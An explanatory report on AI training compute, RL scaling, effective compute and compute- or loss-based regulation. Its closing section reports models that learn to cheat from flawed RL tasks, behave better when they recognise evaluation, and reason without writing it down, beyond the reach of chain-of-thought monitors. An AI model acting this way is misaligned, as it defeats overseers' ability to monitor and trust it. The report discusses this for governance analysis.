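Anthropic co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan both said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and McCandlish added that some of those models had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Anthropic had already said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but it expected future models to be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

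"Most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure may not apply to them.

By a rough calculation, such a run would take only a small part of Anthropic's R&D budget. At the efficiency of the Olmo 3 run, pre-training with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 68 million hours on chips like the H100. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, and Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 would pay for more than 40 such runs. RL used chips about twenty times less efficiently than pre-training in the Olmo 3 run. If the same were true here and a tenth of the FLOP went to RL, the run would cost nearly $400 million, and the same budget would pay for 15 runs.

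According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan says companies still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Some large runs may also never lead to a release. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it in-house. Anthropic reportedly used Opus to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. If so, a count of Sonnet's training compute would leave out a large run that Sonnet depended on.

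### From 1% to an equal share

RL has grown from a tiny share of training compute to a large one. Epoch AI estimates that until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With R1-Zero, post-training's share rose to 3.75%. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that RL for OpenAI's o3 took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training.

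When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model's RL compute as about equal to its pre-training compute. It gave no FLOP counts, so it could have been comparing either FLOP or chip time. If xAI meant chip time, and its RL was as inefficient as Olmo 3's, RL would have used about 5% as many FLOP as pre-training.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the first time a GPT model took less than its predecessor. Reasoning training had made post-training a much better use of compute. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, even though post-training started from about a hundredth of the amount. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training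 gave the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the older methods.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but each RL experiment takes more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI also needed more high-quality training tasks, and it had little time because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

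OpenAI also had too few chips for the jump in training compute that many people expected from GPT-5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and another such jump would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that such a run would probably have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

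Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was running out of cheap ways to scale post-training. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

### The one-off gain from raising RL

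Scaling up RL added little to a training run's total compute only while RL was a small part of it. The table shows the total if pre-training takes 1 unit.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Suppose every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points to a test score, and RL starts at about 1% of the developer's total compute. The first two increases together less than double the total, but the third raises it to about 11 times the original.

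Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. If the budget grows fourfold a year, RL compute gets 0.6 tenfold increases a year instead of three, so RL scaling raises scores only a fifth as much each year as before.

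In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that RL's growth probably couldn't continue for much more than a year. Greenblatt had estimated in May that companies had enough chips for about 30 times as much RL as o3 used, and thought progress might slow once they reached that limit. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months, and some forecasters expected it to return to its older pace of doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

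### Did progress slow in 2026?

Anthropic's progress did not slow. On the company's version of the capabilities index, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026 and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心. That is a rate of about 39 points a year, compared with 13.6 before Mythos Preview. The 39-point rate overstates the pace because it compares a released model with an unreleased one, and it covers only five months. But METR also found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled.

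METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to a summary by Globaia. When METR added other companies' models to the comparison, the speed-up fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up. It may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

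Estimates of the time horizon have become too uncertain to test the forecast well. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its limit. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, the estimate's range covers about 13 months of progress.

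Data from inside companies are less favourable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how quickly models are becoming useful for such work, though this doesn't show that models improved more slowly than in 2025.

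The forecast of a general slowdown has failed so far, but its reasoning about RL may still be right. The forecasters correctly saw that one easy source of progress would run out. But pre-training loss fell faster in 2026, and AI systems did more of the research, so overall progress could speed up even if RL contributed less.

### Why effective compute needs more than one number

Effective compute is meant to combine the gains from better methods and more hardware in one figure. If a company uses 3.5 times as much compute as last year, and better methods make each FLOP worth 4.5 of last year's, its effective compute has grown about 16-fold. Both growth rates are Greenblatt's estimates for 2025.

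In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt tries to estimate how much increases in effective compute improve ability. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute. From this and similar comparisons, he guesses that a tenfold increase could move an AI system up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. It would also allow three times as many copies, each running 25% faster. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

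The conversion works best when models improve in a similar way each year, and reasoning models broke that pattern. There are at least three answers to how much more effective compute o3 had than GPT-4o:

- Measured by pre-training loss, it had almost no more, because the two models' losses are nearly equal.
- By Epoch AI's rough estimate for reasoning training in general, the gain was worth about ten times as much pre-training.
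- Measured by the public index, it had about 24 to 120 times as much. GPT-4 scored 13 points above GPT-3.5 with 10 to 30 times the effective compute, and o3 scored 18 points above GPT-4o.

The last answer assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the index, which may not be true. But the three answers would differ even with perfect data, because the index reflects the effects of RL and long reasoning and loss does not.

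A single compute figure can also be misleading when its parts grow at different rates. Suppose a tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 10 points to a score, and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5. Suppose also that the developer first raises RL compute quickly, then raises both at the same rate.

| | Pre-training | RL | Total | Points gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
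| After one year | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| After two years | 16 | 4 | 20 | 9 |

Total compute grows about fivefold in the first year and fourfold in the second. A forecaster who fitted the score to total compute after the first year would expect a gain of about 14 points in the second year. The model gains only 9, although neither kind of compute has become less effective. Run-time compute adds a third rate, and its effect depends on how much RL the model has had.

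Greenblatt points out other problems. Some improvements help more in larger runs, and recent gains have been much bigger in competition programming and mathematics than elsewhere. Buying more expert-written RL tasks also improves a model, but it doesn't multiply the value of every FLOP the way a better algorithm does.

### How fast each part is growing

The table gives recent estimates of yearly change.

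| Quantity | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times more |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times more |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times more |
| World computing capacity, based on chip sales | 2.6 times more |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times more |
| Compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss | 3 times less |
| Cost of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index | 27 to 73 times less |

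The figure for the largest training runs is the least current, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The spending figures come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, where Josh You finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The last row is Ruiloba Portilla's estimate from earlier.

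The two estimates of world capacity come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing of its research. Running agents requires memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic, so newer chips can increase this capacity faster than their FLOP ratings suggest. Supply can also change quickly, as it did when the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

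These rates shouldn't be multiplied together, because they overlap. Better chips, for example, both increase the capacity to run agents and lower the cost of reaching a given score. The last two rows differ so much partly because better post-training, smaller models and lower prices can also make a given score cheaper to reach, without necessarily changing how much compute a given loss requires.

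AI companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only for a while. Epoch AI describes a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds new capacity. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require annual investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion.

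### What to track in each phase

For pre-training, a forecaster should track loss on a fixed text rather than training compute alone. A forecaster who extended the GPT series would have expected GPT-5 to use 10²⁷ FLOP, and would also have misjudged Claude in 2026. But loss can mislead too, since the fall in OpenAI's loss sped up far more than the public index did in 2026.

Forecasts based only on pre-training had already erred in the other direction, by being too pessimistic. In late 2024, headlines declared that scaling was dead. There was some evidence for this, since the leading companies were mostly releasing smaller models, and Understanding AI described press reports of disappointing results from large training runs. But RL still used so little compute that developers could increase it many times over at almost no extra cost, and the first reasoning models had already appeared.

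For RL, the most useful figure is its share of training in chip time, because this shows how much RL can still grow without much more total compute. Its growth also depends on the supply of useful training tasks, which Greenblatt thought in 2025 was limiting RL more than the supply of chips. If people have to build most of these tasks, RL will grow more slowly than the chip supply allows, but it would keep pace if AI could generate them. The slowdown forecast tracked RL's share of compute well but missed the changes in pre-training and research.

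For run-time compute, a forecaster should track the cost and number of tokens per completed task, on real work as well as on benchmarks. If scores rise while the cost per task stays constant, the models have improved. If the cost rises just as fast as the scores, users may only be buying more attempts or longer reasoning.

None of these measures captures how much AI speeds up research, which many forecasters underestimated. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Anthropic's growing use of Claude was an early sign, but usage is only a rough guide because it includes failed experiments as well as successful ones.

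## What happens to rules that count only training compute?

Training compute is a poorer guide to a model's abilities than it used to be, because RL and longer reasoning can add a lot of ability with little or no extra training compute. Rules based on training compute still work as a first filter, since run-time compute can make up for only a limited shortfall in training.

Governments chose to regulate by training compute when pre-training was the main source of progress. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were all preparing or revising AI laws that largely assumed bigger pre-training runs would produce more capable models. Training compute is also a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before a run starts, and most companies can tell from that one number that the rules don't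 apply to them.

### What the laws count

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives three examples of training-compute thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model counts as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, combined with a revenue test | The company has to meet transparency requirements |
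| President Biden's executive order on AI (rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The company had to report information about the model |

None of these rules counts the compute a released model uses to answer customers. But according to Ord, run-time compute used during training does count towards the EU threshold. That should include compute a developer uses to generate RL rollouts or synthetic data.

Such details can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. The example model from the first section took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. If its developer made the RL run 100 times larger, RL would add about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. Generating rollouts accounts for a quarter of the RL compute, and leaving it out would bring the total down to 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

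Even when a rule counts all training compute, RL counts for little because it does so little arithmetic per hour of chip time. At Olmo 3's efficiency, a developer who used as much chip time for RL as for pre-training would add only 5% to the total.

The 10²⁶ threshold also misses some leading models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute. But SB 53 uses its threshold to identify companies rather than models, so one larger model may be enough to bring a company under the law.

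### If run-time compute grows in deployment

Ord argues that the effects on governance depend on where companies use the extra run-time compute. If they use it mainly to answer customers, the quality each customer gets depends more on what that customer can pay. OpenAI, for example, charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most run-time compute.

Suppose a new model needs 100 times as much compute per task as one that is equally capable because of more pre-training. The same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks with the new model, so it has less effect on the world at first. The first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them.

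Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would matter somewhat less, because free parameters save a user little if most of the cost is in running the model. Stealing a company's parameters would be less worthwhile for the same reason. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, puts this more strongly. The later version adds that some kinds of misuse could become easier, because a criminal may need only a few very good answers.

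Using 100,000 times as much compute on one of the long answers from the first section would take a billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at Claude Opus 4.5's price. Many criminal groups could afford that, but it would help them more with a cyberattack than with a biological weapon, because an agent can test a cyberattack by running it and no program can check a biological weapon in the same way.

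Governments would also find AI harder to monitor. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but companies can spread run-time compute over many sites. Watching the biggest data centres would therefore reveal less, and export controls on chips would probably be less effective.

### If run-time compute grows inside training

If companies use the extra run-time compute to train better models instead, outsiders may know less about the models those companies have. A developer could improve its best model in a loop of search and training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The compute for this counts towards the EU AI Act's threshold, but Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only once the company puts the model on the EU market. Until then, the company could use a much stronger model internally without regulators or the public knowing. Its release would be a bigger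 shock, and governments would have had less time to prepare.

In October 2025 Ord was unsure whether this loop would work for language models, since no company was known to have done it successfully. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions have become more favourable, partly because developers have been halving the size of models relative to the Chinchilla optimum about every 15 months, so generating training data takes less compute. But this doesn't show that any company is running the loop.

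Companies can have stronger models than outsiders realise. OpenAI and Anthropic both included unreleased models in the loss records they published in late 2026, and outsiders know how those models compare only because the companies chose to disclose this.

### A model just below the line

Ord's example of how a threshold could fail is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more run-time compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The figure fits a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

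effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of run-time compute

A 10,000-fold increase is four orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The model would therefore perform as if its developer had pre-trained it with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which is above both the European and Californian thresholds.

Ruiloba Portilla's data support a weaker version of Ord's concern. Models well below the EU threshold matched models at the threshold on GPQA Diamond by using 14 times as many tokens. But the gains from extra tokens flattened out in models from every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful and that a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ looks less likely than Ord feared.

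The data cover only single runs of each benchmark, so they don't settle the matter. They leave out repeated attempts with a filter to pick the best, which is how someone might use an enormous amount of compute on a few important tasks. The number of tokens that models can use productively has also generally grown over time.

A regulator could account for run-time compute by lowering the training threshold. To catch every model that can perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would have to be around 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cover many more developers, most of whom would never use enough run-time compute to reach that performance.

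### Proposed repairs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence that would count every phase. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and oversight above 10²², and prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, about twice the RL run in the first section's example. The post-training limit would stop a developer from adding a huge RL run to a small base model. But regulators would have to decide where pre-training ends, and mid-training blurs that boundary.

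Including run-time compute in a threshold is harder, because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model, whereas existing thresholds identify potentially dangerous models. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning, but acknowledges that this would make the rules more complicated. The lower threshold might also become the only one that matters, since leading models now routinely receive such training.

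Regulators could instead test what a model can do with plenty of run-time compute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for run-time compute, and the EU's AI Office can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. According to Ord, SB 53 doesn't allow regulators to switch to capability thresholds.

Test results, however, depend on the tester's choices. A test with a small token budget can miss an ability, but a larger budget doesn't always raise the score, as happened with Claude Opus 5 on coding tests. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Full test results are available only after training, while developers can estimate compute beforehand.

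Another option is to regulate large developers, whatever models they train. This would cover unreleased models and every kind of compute, and Ord thinks the risk of hidden progress strengthens the case for it. But a small company can build a capable model too, for example by training an open-weight model on a stronger model's outputs. If run-time compute replaces some training, the initial cost of competing falls, and a rule based on the developer's size could miss more of the capable developers.

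In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. A cap would then limit the share used for research and development that makes models more capable, which starts at 64% for the company in their example. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

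Such a cap needs a definition of capability research that companies can't easily get around. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting everything a company does would be simplest but would also restrict safety research. They propose a narrower definition and accept that it will be imprecise, because they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress.

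### The dispute over limits on loss

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over whether limits should be based on pre-training loss. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and not go past it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

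A limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, doesn't become weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given loss keeps falling threefold a year, after two years a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP will allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit was set. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. Developers can also measure loss during pre-training and stop a run before loss falls below the limit.

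Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL, so a limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Kaplan says this would cost them almost nothing, according to 凤凰网. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, but it could still be extremely capable.

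A less obvious trick would be to make a model give one common token a probability of one in ten billion when it should give 50%. If that token makes up 1% of the text, the average loss rises by 0.22. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of 0.92, about the same as GPT-4. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or fine-tune the model to see whether its loss quickly recovers. Larsen and colleagues expect these checks to catch crude manipulation, but warn that it may be unclear whether other changes, such as a new tokeniser, count as cheating.

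Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more RL, which he considers riskier. If a flawed task rewards cheating, RL teaches the model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (simulated settings where models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores were lower for models with larger pre-training, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is only weak evidence that pre-training is the safer way to improve a model. Kaplan cautions that models have become more aware of when they are being evaluated, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

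Stronger pre-training has its own risk, as Kaplan acknowledges, because a better base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where a chain-of-thought monitor can't detect it. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Both findings support Pachocki's idea of linking limits on pre-training to progress in monitoring.

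The two proposals differ less than the dispute suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that loss does not account for RL and reasoning, and he wanted other measurements alongside it, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan would also track a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also favours placing outside auditors inside companies and requiring a delay before a new model helps develop the next one.

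Deciding where to set a loss limit would still be difficult. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss even without Kaplan's additions, though they prefer other ways to slow AI development. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pre-training methods while the limit was in force. A company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up quickly. They still think the delay would be worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good. They want a reasonable third party to judge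 whether companies comply, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.
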